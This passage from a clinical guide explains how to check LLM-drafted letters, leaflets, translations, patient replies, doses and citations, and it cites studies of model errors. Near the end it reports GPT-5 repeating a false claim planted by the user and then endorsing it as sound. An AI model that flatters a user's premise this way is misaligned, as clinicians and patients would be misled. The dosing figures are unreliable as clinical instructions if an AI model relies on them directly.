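| 8. She should stop apixaban 48 hours before a colonoscopy. | Second authoritative source | The GP deletes it, because the hospital will give its own instructions |
| 9. Please also consider a CT scan. | The GP's own judgement | The GP had not planned this and has to decide whether she needs it |

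The GP can check the first six lines against information they already have, and three of the six are wrong. The error in line 4 is the easiest to miss because a negative answer looks routine and the patient may well have no such history, but the clinic would assume that somebody had asked.

Deleting line 8 is quicker than verifying it, and the letter loses nothing. Deletion is often the best way to handle general advice that a model has added to a letter between doctors. Line 7 has to stay because it affects how soon the clinic sees her.

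The GP then goes back through the consultation to look for anything the draft left out. The patient had mentioned that she nearly fainted on the stairs that morning and that she is her husband's only carer, but the draft includes neither fact. The near-faint could make the referral more urgent, and the clinic needs to know about her husband before it asks her to spend a day in hospital.

A colleague who hadn't met the patient could confirm lines 1 and 2 and look up lines 7 and 8. They would have to check lines 3 to 6 against the transcript, if the practice had kept it, or the consultation note. If a scribe had written that note with the same mistakes, "three months" and "indigestion" would appear there too, and the colleague would find nothing to correct.

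## Can patient information and replies to patients be delegated?

Clinicians can delegate the wording of text for patients, but they need to check it more strictly than a letter to a colleague, because no professional reads it after release. A GP will probably ring the ward about an impossible dose in a discharge summary, while a patient who reads the same dose in a leaflet may take it.

The right check depends on the task. When an LLM rewrites an approved text in plain language, the clinician can compare the draft with the original. A new leaflet has no original, so somebody has to look up its facts. A translation has an original, but the clinician often can't read the translation. A good reply to a patient's question depends on a clinical judgement that nobody has made yet when the model writes its draft.

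### Do plain-language versions help patients?

A randomised trial at a hospital in Wuppertal, Germany, suggests that plain-language discharge summaries can better prepare patients to look after themselves. In early 2025, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation*, gave 64 patients a standard discharge summary and another 64 a plain-language version, which GPT-4o had written from the standard one and the treating physician had reviewed. At discharge, patients with the plain version scored about 9.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1) on a questionnaire about their knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after themselves.

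The questionnaire doesn't measure whether these patients later took their medicines correctly or whether the summaries were accurate. A clear summary with a wrong dose could make a patient just as confident. The trial compared GPT-4o's text with a summary meant for doctors, so a plain-language summary written by a person might have helped as much.

*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding more directly. The 48 participants were standardised patients, people who play patients in medical training. Each read a hospital letter and GPT-4's plain version of it, in random order, and answered open questions about safety points such as medicine changes and warning symptoms. They could look back at the letter, so the questions tested whether they could find and understand the information, not whether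 they remembered it.

| Safety points | Hospital letter | GPT-4's plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 413 of 1,073 (38%) | 490 of 1,073 (46%) |
| Partly stated | 287 (27%) | 322 (30%) |
| Missed | 373 (35%) | 261 (24%) |

Most of the gain was in medicines, where participants fully stated 67% of the points after the plain version and 51% after the hospital letter. They also did better on follow-up arrangements. The plain version helped much less with preventing complications, such as knowing what to do about the symptoms of low blood sugar, and participants still missed 37% of those points. Real patients would probably do worse with both letters. They are ill and worried, and most of the participants whose education was recorded had a degree.

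Plain versions were also easier to understand in other studies. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, readers answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with ChatGPT's versions of medical reports and 62% with the originals. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 38 studies, nearly all of OpenAI's models. Patients and other lay readers rated the original reports 2.2 out of 5 for understandability and the rewritten ones 4.0.

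### How a true sentence can mislead

The comparison by Holderried and colleagues left out 5 of the original 72 safety points because GPT-4 had omitted them from its letters. Including them did not change the overall result, but patients can't act on a warning that is missing from a letter, even if they understand the rest of it.

The letters came from the same group's earlier study, *What's Going On With Me*, in which GPT-4 wrote five plain versions of each hospital letter. None of the 15 versions contained every safety point from its original. Most versions left out 11 of the 72 points altogether, and six of those 11 concerned preventing complications. Points about preventing complications are often conditional instructions ("if this happens, do that"), which are harder to put simply than an appointment date.

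Even when the information is kept, its meaning can change. The first three examples below come from *What's Going On With Me*. The fourth comes from *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, in which a model wrote discharge instructions, and the fifth from *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, in which radiologists reviewed simplified scan reports. The last column lists possible consequences, not ones that occurred.

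| Intended message | LLM's version | What a patient might do |
|---|---|---|
| Take atorvastatin 20 mg in the morning | Take "one tablet every morning" | Take a double dose from an old box of 40 mg tablets |
| Avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen | Avoid "anti-inflammatory pain medications" | Keep taking ibuprofen, not knowing that it is one |
| Avoid these painkillers because they can damage your kidneys | Painkillers "may have also strained your kidneys" | Read this as history and not as an instruction |
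| Stop atenolol, because metoprolol replaces it | You have started metoprolol | Take both drugs, which could slow the heart dangerously |
| You have a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) in your liver | You have a "tumour" in your liver | Believe that they have another cancer |

Nothing in the middle column is plainly false. A haemangioma is a tumour in the technical sense, and the patient did start metoprolol. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence is true could therefore approve the whole column. To catch these changes, the reviewer has to check each dose, condition and warning in the original against the new version, and ask whether a patient who read the new version would do the right thing.

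A plain-language letter also needs some new material. If it mentions sleep apnoea, it has to explain what that is, which the hospital letter won't do. In *What's Going On With Me*, 31 of 860 sentences were medically wrong, and 22 of the 31 consisted of information that GPT-4 had added. About 11% of the sentences it added were wrong, compared with at most 1.5% of those it took from the hospital letter. The restated facts therefore need only the first level of checking, but the added explanations need the second.

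### Readability scores and patients' preferences

Hospitals can measure how simple a text is with a readability formula. One for German estimates the school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.2744 × M + 0.2656 × S − 1.1693

where M is the percentage of words with three or more syllables and S is the average number of words per sentence. English formulas work in much the same way.

Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "Take one tablet each morning unless your pulse is below 50". Cutting the last six words lowers the sentence's score by 6 × 0.2656 ≈ 1.6 grades. The lower score counts as an improvement, although the patient has lost the warning.

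Readability formulas can also fail to show a real benefit. Sheldon and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT-4 rewrote clinic letters. The reading age fell only from 17 to 16 on one formula and did not change significantly on four others, but the 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.4 out of 5 with the new letters and 2.6 with the old ones.

Patients can judge whether a text is clear, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it is complete. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026), parents and heart specialists rated GPT-4o mini's summaries of notes from a children's intensive care unit. The parents found the summaries more helpful than the specialists expected families to find them. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models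 via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred Gemma 3's simplified reports to those written by professionals, but both expert reviewers found the professionals' versions more complete. These opinions are compatible, since leaving things out can help make a text easier to read.

Better prompts may not stop LLMs from dropping or adding facts. In *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked six LLMs to rewrite 100 research abstracts for different readers. The models kept only about half of the facts linking diseases to causes, drugs and risks, and lost some even when asked to make the text longer. Prompts written to target the types of fact the models most often dropped or added made no significant difference. The 50% figure shouldn't be applied to patient letters, because patients don't need every fact in a research abstract and because GPT-4 did the counting, with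 people checking samples. The failure of the corrective prompts is more relevant, because many clinics would try such prompts first.

### An example letter can contaminate the draft

Another common piece of advice is to show the model a good example. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested this at Essen University Hospital in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*. A molecular tumour board is a meeting where specialists recommend cancer treatment based on the tumour's genetic changes. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of eight models on automatic measures, wrote two plain-language letters for each of 25 patients, one from instructions alone and one with extracts from an expert's letter as an example. Seven oncologists checked the unedited drafts for errors.

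The example made the drafts more similar to experts' letters, and the automatic scores rose. But 10 of the 25 drafts written with the example contained at least one critical error (one that could harm the patient), compared with 5 of the 25 written without it. With so few letters, the difference could be due to chance, but many of the extra errors clearly came from the example. In six letters, the model copied content from it, including a drug that was not indicated for the patient and clinical trials unrelated to their cancer.

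A clinic that includes an example letter in its prompt should first remove the drugs, doses and trial names from it. The reviewer should also know what the example contained, because a treatment copied from it will look natural in a letter about the same disease.

The oncologists typically expected the drafts to need little editing (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), but a letter that needs only one correction can still be dangerous if that correction is missed.

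Serious errors seem rarer in simplified radiology reports. Alabed and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of the rewritten reports contained an error and 0.9% a clinically significant one, although the second figure comes from only two studies. Most radiology reports describe findings and don't recommend treatment, so there are fewer instructions for a model to get wrong. At a rate of 0.9%, a department that released 1,000 reports without review would still send out about nine with a clinically significant error.

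### General leaflets

Studies of leaflets have concentrated on readability. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that LLMs consistently made these materials easier to read but often missed the sixth-grade level (age 11 to 12) that the American Medical Association recommends. Newer models were not always better at reaching a set level. In Han's study, GPT-4o mini was prompted to write at a sixth- to eighth-grade level, but its summaries came out at grade 10.6.

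*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability* found that ChatGPT-3.5 improved the readability of German health websites by about nine points on a common scale, and the newer GPT-4o by about five. The study assumes that checking an LLM's version takes less time than rewriting the text by hand. That is plausible for a short page, but the checker must be able to write such a page themselves.

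Some of the gains come from heavy cutting. Gemini shortened texts about reproductive genetics from an average of 450 words to 235, according to *Artificial intelligence-simplified information to advance reproductive genetic literacy and health equity*. Some of what it cut was no doubt padding, but a word count can't show whether it also cut, for instance, the chance that a normal test result is wrong.

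In all these studies, the models started from an existing text, so the results are a poor guide to leaflets that an LLM writes from a short prompt. The facts in those leaflets come from the model's training and may be out of date. Clinicians should look for an approved leaflet before generating a new one. If the approved leaflet is too hard to read, they can have the LLM simplify it and then check the new version against the original.

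A general leaflet deserves more checking than a letter to one patient because its errors reach every reader. The expected harm grows in proportion to the number of readers, but the time needed to check the leaflet does not. A pharmacist who spends an hour checking a leaflet for 500 patients spends about seven seconds per patient, so a thorough check that would take too long for a single letter is practical for a leaflet.

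### Translation

A clinician's approval doesn't verify a translation into a language they can't read. They can check that the headings and numbers are in place, but not whether a "do not" has been dropped.

The risk also depends on the language. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong et al., 2019) found that 92% of sentences were translated accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021) tested seven languages and found that 94% of the Spanish translations preserved the meaning, but only 55% of the Armenian ones did.

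These results are old, and current LLMs probably translate better. But they are still trained on far more Spanish text than Armenian, so a hospital can't assume that a tool it has tested in Spanish will be safe in Armenian.

A 2024 US federal rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions and medicine leaflets would nearly always meet at least one of these conditions. A qualified translator has to know the specialised vocabulary, so a receptionist who speaks the language at home may not qualify.

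Some clinicians ask the LLM to translate the text back into English and compare the result with the original. This can expose a large error, such as a missing paragraph. But if the LLM wrongly treats two medical terms as equivalent, it may make the same mistake in both directions, and the English will look correct.

### Replies to patients' messages

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI replies so far. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies, from 10,105 patients of a rural US health system. They used most of these conversations to train models and ran the tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Another LLM compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated how much the clinician would have had to delete and add. No clinician edited the drafts,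 so the study estimates the amount of editing but doesn't measure clinicians' time.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians usually include, reduced the expected editing by 26%. This figure combines two others. Only 20% of the draft's content matched the clinician's reply (the precision), and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician wrote (the recall). The score is their harmonic mean:

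2 × 0.20 × 0.43 / (0.20 + 0.43) ≈ 0.27

which is close to the published 0.26. In other words, the clinician would delete about four-fifths of the draft and still have to write more than half of the reply. Someone who writes from scratch has nothing to delete, so a 26% reduction on this measure doesn't mean that the reply takes 26% less time.

Much of the editing reflects clinicians' preferences, since they answer the same message in different ways. In a study by Seegmiller and colleagues, using one clinician's reply as another's draft reduced the expected editing by only 24%. The amount of editing therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of each draft was bad.

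The differences in the replies' content are more worrying. The table gives the share of replies with each type of content. The drafts came from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The models had no special prompting or training.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | LLM drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
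| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The clinicians often asked for more information where the models explained the problem and recommended a treatment. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she constantly felt sick. The model's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

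A prompt that described the usual content of replies raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms from 2% to 26%, but 94% of these drafts still offered an assessment. Further training on examples of better and worse replies brought both figures closer to the clinicians'. So developers can partly fix the lack of questions, though a model that asks more questions won't necessarily ask the right one.

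The drafts were also too long. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, but that a draft needing changes to three-quarters of its text may take more effort than writing the reply from scratch. He guesses that a draft would help much only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it, and none of the tested models is close to that.

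Earlier studies had similar results. *Artificial intelligence–generated draft replies to patient inbox messages* (2024) describes a pilot at Stanford in which clinicians used the drafts for 20% of their replies. *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024) describes a simulation by researchers at Harvard-affiliated hospitals in which GPT-4 answered invented questions from patients with cancer. Most of its potentially harmful errors were in judging how urgent the problem was.

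### Why judging urgency is not a wording task

Changing "this week" to "today" in a drafted reply takes a clinician a second. Noticing that the change is needed is harder, because nothing in the draft's wording shows it. Physicians who reviewed replies with planted errors often missed the errors in the two replies that overlooked an emergency.

Urgency depends on the worst plausible explanation as well as the most likely one. Suppose a patient writes that their calf has been sore since a long flight, and that there is a 3% chance of a blood clot. Suppose also that leaving a clot for a week is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit today. The expected harm of waiting is 0.03 × 100 = 3, while the expected harm of a visit today is at most 1. The patient should come in, even though they have probably only strained a muscle. (The numbers are invented, and clinicians make this judgement without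 calculating it.) A draft reply that attributes the pain to muscle strain and recommends rest would usually be right, but it would endanger the 3 in 100 such patients who have a clot.

A patient's message may leave out facts the clinician needs to judge how serious the problem is, such as whether a leg is swollen or that this patient never complains. A patient may write "since this morning" on Friday evening, and the clinician may not open the message until Monday. If the draft reply doesn't include a question about such facts and the clinician doesn't notice the omission, the reply will address a less serious problem than the one the patient has.

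A new symptom therefore needs the third level of checking. The clinician reads the patient's message before the draft reply, decides how soon someone needs to see the patient, and notes what to ask. After that, an LLM can safely help with the wording. A clinician might type "clot possible, come today, go to A&E if breathless" and ask for a kind, clear message. They can then check the result against their own instructions, as they would check a dictated letter.

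Many patient messages don't raise a new clinical question. If a patient asks whether to fast before a blood test, or how to get a copy of a letter, the answer is in the clinic's own instructions, and a member of staff can check the draft reply against them. Staff can also check a draft that explains a normal result if the doctor has already interpreted it. But someone still has to read the whole message first, because patients sometimes mention a symptom such as chest pain at the end of a request for a repeat prescription.

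### A leaflet from prompt to release

In this invented example, a nurse at a British rheumatology clinic wants a one-page leaflet for patients starting methotrexate, an arthritis drug taken once a week. The published leaflets are accurate, but patients tell her they are too long.

Before opening the LLM, she lists what every patient must know: the weekly dose, folic acid (a vitamin that reduces side effects), blood tests, warning symptoms, drugs to avoid, pregnancy, and whom to call. She takes this list from the clinic's protocol, not the LLM's draft, because she will use it to check the draft for omissions. In her prompt, she includes the list, asks for short sentences, and tells the model to leave blanks for doses and telephone numbers.

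| Sentence in the draft | Needs a source? | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Methotrexate calms your immune system and eases swollen joints. | Yes | Nurse | Correct |
| 2. Take it once a week, on the same day each week. | Yes | Pharmacist | Correct, but the pharmacist adds "never every day" |
| 3. Take four tablets each time. | No, it doesn't belong in a general leaflet | Nurse | Deleted, because the dose differs between patients |
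| 4. Take folic acid every day. | Yes, the clinic's protocol | Pharmacist | Wrong here, as this clinic prescribes it once a week on a different day |
| 5. Some antibiotics may not suit you. | Yes | Pharmacist | Too vague, so the pharmacist names trimethoprim and co-trimoxazole and writes "do not take" |
| 6. If you get a sore throat, fever or bruising, mention it at your next appointment. | Yes, and a judgement of urgency | Rheumatologist | Dangerous, as the patient must call straight away |
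| 7. You will have a blood test every three months. | Yes, the clinic's protocol | Nurse | True only later, because tests are more frequent at first |
| 8. We know that starting a new medicine can be worrying. | No | Nurse | Kept |

The model did not follow the instruction about doses in line 3. The most serious error is in line 6. These symptoms can mean that the drug has damaged the patient's bone marrow, and the next appointment may be weeks away. Line 6 lists the right symptoms in plain English, so a reviewer who checked only the symptoms would approve it.

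The nurse then rechecks her list and finds nothing about pregnancy, although the prompt included this topic. Methotrexate can seriously harm an unborn baby, and the advice differs for women and men. So the pharmacist writes this part from the official product information instead of asking the LLM to add it.

A volunteer who has never taken methotrexate reads the corrected page. The nurse asks what they would do if they woke up with a fever on a Saturday. She asks this rather than whether the page is clear, because people tend to say yes to that. The volunteer says they would ring the advice line, and the nurse realises it closes at weekends. She adds an out-of-hours number and dials both numbers to check that they work.

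The pharmacist and the rheumatologist approve the final text, and the nurse adds the date, her name and the next review date. The leaflet is now ready for release in English. A patient who reads only Polish will need a translation that a qualified translator has checked.

A month later, a colleague asks the LLM to shorten the leaflet to fit on a card. Every sentence in the leaflet has been reviewed, but the card is a new AI draft. The model may have cut "never every day" to save space, so the nurse goes through her list again.

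## Which facts need a second authoritative source, and what counts as one?

A fact needs a second authoritative source if the clinician can't confirm it from the patient's record and a mistake in it could change treatment. The table lists the main kinds of such facts and why a careful reader can miss an error in each.

| Kind of fact | Why a wrong one reads well |
|---|---|
| Doses and units | "5 mg" and "50 mg" fit the same sentence, as do milligrams and micrograms |
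| Adjustments for weight or kidney function | The dose may be normal for most patients but not for this one |
| Interactions | Nothing in two drugs' names shows whether they are safe together |
| Contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) | A missing warning leaves no gap, and a false one sounds prudent |
| Guideline thresholds | One cut-off looks like another, and committees change them |
| Literature references | Authors, journal and year follow a pattern that is easy to fill with invented details |
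| Calculated scores | The reader sees only the result, and a wrong result is often a possible one |

### Doses and adjustments for the patient

A wrong dose is often one that doctors prescribe for other patients. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly recommended that cancer patients receive 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. Cancer patients usually receive it every 3 to 12 weeks, generally for no more than two years before a reassessment. Doctors use the six-month schedule for osteoporosis, so a clinician who only checked that the schedule exists would have approved it.

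Children's doses are another common source of error because they depend on age and weight. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini could find mistakes in 60 children's prescriptions. The models' accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%.

Kidney failure makes dosing harder still because the body clears many drugs more slowly, while dialysis removes some of them. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six AI tools for antibiotic doses for three such patients, an adult with kidney failure and two children on continuous dialysis. Six investigators each put all three cases to every tool between July and September 2025, mostly using free versions. They compared the answers with doses they had agreed on from published research and with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Each investigator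 also asked one tool the same questions three times.

| Tool | Agreement with published research | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average spread in daily dose when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 6% | 248% |

A spread of 100% means the highest daily dose was twice the lowest. ChatGPT's highest dose was therefore, on average, nearly six times its lowest for the same patient and question. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine, a dose that could damage the nervous system.

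Three cases are too few to rank the tools, and these were hard cases in which experts often give a range instead of a single dose. Newer versions may also do better. The results are probably weak evidence about the usual dose of a common drug for a healthy adult, but they are a good reason to look up any dose that depends on the patient's kidney function.

### Interactions and contraindications

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the medication lists of 101 intensive care patients in Turkey in September 2025. The researchers asked it to report only major interactions and combinations to avoid, then compared its alerts with those from UpToDate's interaction checker.

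GPT-5 produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient. UpToDate classified only 80 of these interactions (11%) as serious and 297 as milder, and listed no interaction for the other 349. Some of those 349 alerts may be more reasonable than this suggests, because the researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two blood pressure drugs, as interactions in UpToDate. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate listed as major.

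GPT-5 was no better at identifying drug combinations that a patient should never take. It put 87 pairs in this category, and 12 of them had the same rating in UpToDate. Missed warnings can do harm, and so can false alarms, because a doctor who believes a false alarm may withhold a drug that the patient needs.

The study's headline sensitivity of 69.8% measures how often GPT-5's choice between two severity classes matched UpToDate's, not how many interactions GPT-5 found. The figures for patients are hard to reconcile, because UpToDate supposedly found a serious interaction in 84 of the 101 patients, yet the median number of interactions per patient was zero. The counts of alerts are more useful, although UpToDate is a reference and not a record of what harmed patients.

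Comparable figures for contraindications that depend on the patient's condition, such as pregnancy, are harder to find.

### Guideline thresholds

European heart guidelines define risk classes that help clinicians decide how intensively to treat people. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eleven models classified 60 invented patients. Accuracy ranged from 42% for GPT-5 Nano to 67% for GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the correct classes and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.68 and a group of eight clinicians scored 0.52. The clinicians' judgement would therefore have been a poor check on GPT-5's.

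Looking up the threshold is not always enough, because the AI may have misread the patient's details. Masthoff, Zipser and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, tested several versions of GPT on the records of 106 patients with liver cancer. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 assigned the wrong cancer stage to 13% of patients with a short prompt and 26% with a long one. Across the versions, errors most often came from misreading the scan report, for example the number or size of the tumours. The clinician has to check these details against the patient's record before applying the guideline's rule.

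### Calculated scores

The MELD score estimates how severe a patient's liver disease is from three blood results. Masthoff and colleagues used this version:

MELD = 10 × (0.957 ln(creatinine) + 0.378 ln(bilirubin) + 1.12 ln(INR) + 0.643)

where ln is the natural logarithm, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and the other two results are in mg/dL. A patient with a creatinine of 2.0, a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.5 scores about 22. Many laboratories report bilirubin in µmol/L, in which case the same result is 51. Someone who puts 51 into the formula gets a score of about 32. Both scores are possible, so nobody could find the mistake by reading the result.

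GPT-5.4 got 3.8% of MELD scores wrong with the short prompt and 14.2% wrong with the long prompt, which included the formula. The error rates for a second liver score, ALBI, were the same. Most of GPT-5.4's errors with the long prompt were arithmetic mistakes, whereas earlier versions of GPT had mostly failed because they used the wrong formula.

Other models still gain a lot from having the formula. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on 1,100 tasks involving 55 medical calculators. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 81.5% when the prompt included the calculator's rules. Some of the original errors came from mixing up versions of a formula. MELD has a newer version, MELD 3.0, and a common formula for kidney function has versions from 2009 and 2021.

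Clinical scores are harder for a model to calculate when it must also find the inputs. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave 23 models loosely worded tasks and a database of patient records to search, and even Claude Opus 4.5 calculated only 34% of the results correctly. It is safer to check each input and its units against the chart, then enter the checked values into a maintained calculator.

### Literature references

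A reference can fail because the paper doesn't exist, because the citation details are wrong, or because the paper doesn't support the claim. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked references that GPT-5 gave for orthopaedic guidelines against PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 49% were correct in every detail, though some of the rest had just minor typing errors. Nobody checked whether the papers supported the claims, so the share of references that were fully correct and also supported the claim could be lower than 49%.

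*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked references from three newer models and found that nearly all were real, although GLM-5.1 invented some clinical trial numbers. But between 11% and 16% of the real references pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. These figures are estimates from two LLMs that read only titles and abstracts. Searching for a paper's title will catch invented papers but will probably miss many of the remaining errors.

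### Four tests of an authoritative source

A source is authoritative for a clinical fact if it is current, accountable, specific to the patient and place, and not derived from the AI output.

A current source carries a date or edition, and its publisher still maintains it. A printed dosing card in a drawer may fail this test even if a good hospital produced it.

An accountable source has a named person or organisation that is responsible for its contents and corrects mistakes. Publication alone doesn't guarantee this. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators that came with MedCalc-Bench, a test set published at a leading AI conference. Because of one misspelled word in the code, a score of overall illness never added the points for liver disease.

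A source also has to apply to the particular patient and the place where they are being treated. The zoledronic acid schedule was for a different disease, and a guideline can also be wrong for the patient because it was written for another country. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries tested OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians made by a US company, on ten common conditions. They rated 88% of its answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but the answers matched management guidelines better for the United States than for other countries.

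The last test excludes anything that repeats the AI's answer. A colleague's note fails if the colleague copied the dose from the same chatbot. The AI summary above a page of search results also fails, so the clinician needs to read the entry itself.

The following sources can pass all four tests, but each has a weak point.

| Source | Most useful for | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| National formulary | Usual doses, interactions, contraindications | Short entries may not cover an unusual patient |
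| Product label | Strength, licensed doses and contraindications of one product | Often silent on unlicensed uses, which are common in children |
| The guideline itself | Thresholds and recommended treatments | There may be a newer edition |
| Local policy | Choice of antibiotic, monitoring, referral routes | May lag behind national guidance |
| Original paper | Whether a reference is real and what the study found | One study may not apply to the patient |
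| Pharmacist | Complicated patients, or sources that disagree | Not independent if the pharmacist relies on the same AI tool |

Sources can disagree. In the study by Hambrick and colleagues, Claude's doses matched the researchers' reading of the literature far more often than they matched Lexicomp, so the two references must have differed in some cases. A clinic can decide in advance which source takes priority. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, 2026) used a German dosing database and the product label, and preferred the more recent one when they differed. If that didn't settle the question, they turned to guidelines, original papers and the European Medicines Agency.

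Pharmacists also miss medication problems. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists working alone identified 46% of the problems in test cases. With help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, they identified 61%, though the difference could be due to chance. They were worse at finding wrong dosage regimens with the model's help. A clinician who asks a pharmacist about a dose should therefore ask them to look it up, without first telling them what the AI recommended.

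### Search tools that cite their sources

Some AI tools search for documents before writing an answer, then link to those documents. OpenEvidence is the best-known such tool for clinicians. Its chief executive calls it a search engine and says that every answer comes with sources (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). In the dosing study, all of OpenEvidence's sources were real and relevant to the patient, while Gemini and Claude both cited papers that did not exist.

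In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five measures, including accuracy and the quality of sources. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the survey, and about half of the physicians had an account with it.

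This preference doesn't show that the cited pages support the answers. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers without the citations, yet they rated the quality of the sources. Even those who saw the citations probably opened few of them, since the median comparison took about two minutes.

Researchers who have checked the citations in AI output have found that the cited pages often don't support the statements. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini writes above the search results. They estimate that the cited page supported 57% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it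 cited gave that advice.

Overviews answering high-risk questions were also more likely to cite no sources (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions). AI Overviews are a consumer product, so the 57% shouldn't be applied to clinical tools, but clinicians also see them when they search Google. Agnoli and colleagues found no link between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate it was, so an impressive list of sources is no reason to trust the answer.

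A tool can attach a link to a statement it did not draw from that source, so the source may not support the statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that retrieves documents. They found that whether the model adds a citation is separable from whether it drew the statement from the cited passage.

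Exact quotations should make checking easier, because the clinician can compare the claim with the source's words. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave each model the relevant sections and told it to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Another LLM then judged whether the quotes supported the whole claim.

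| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims the quotes fully supported | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |

Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the sections the models had received. A quote might support the choice of drug, for example, while the condition for starting it came two sentences later. Claude Opus 5 was therefore right far more often than its quotes showed. But about 15% of its claims still lacked full support after the second search, and a reader can't tell which ones without opening the guideline.

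Lee, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI*, advise emergency physicians to prefer tools that cite sources and then to evaluate those sources. That seems right, because a citation can help the clinician find the second source, but the source only counts as a check once the clinician has read the relevant passage.

### Asking the same model or another one

Asking the model whether its answer is correct mostly tests whether it will repeat its reasoning. Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, asked GPT-5 to write a short review of placenta percreta, a dangerous condition in which the placenta grows through the wall of the womb. Their instructions included the false claim that well-prepared smaller hospitals can now manage these operations. GPT-5 repeated the claim in a fluent text with nine appropriate references.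 When they asked whether the content was sound, it answered that this framing was "consistent with current thinking".

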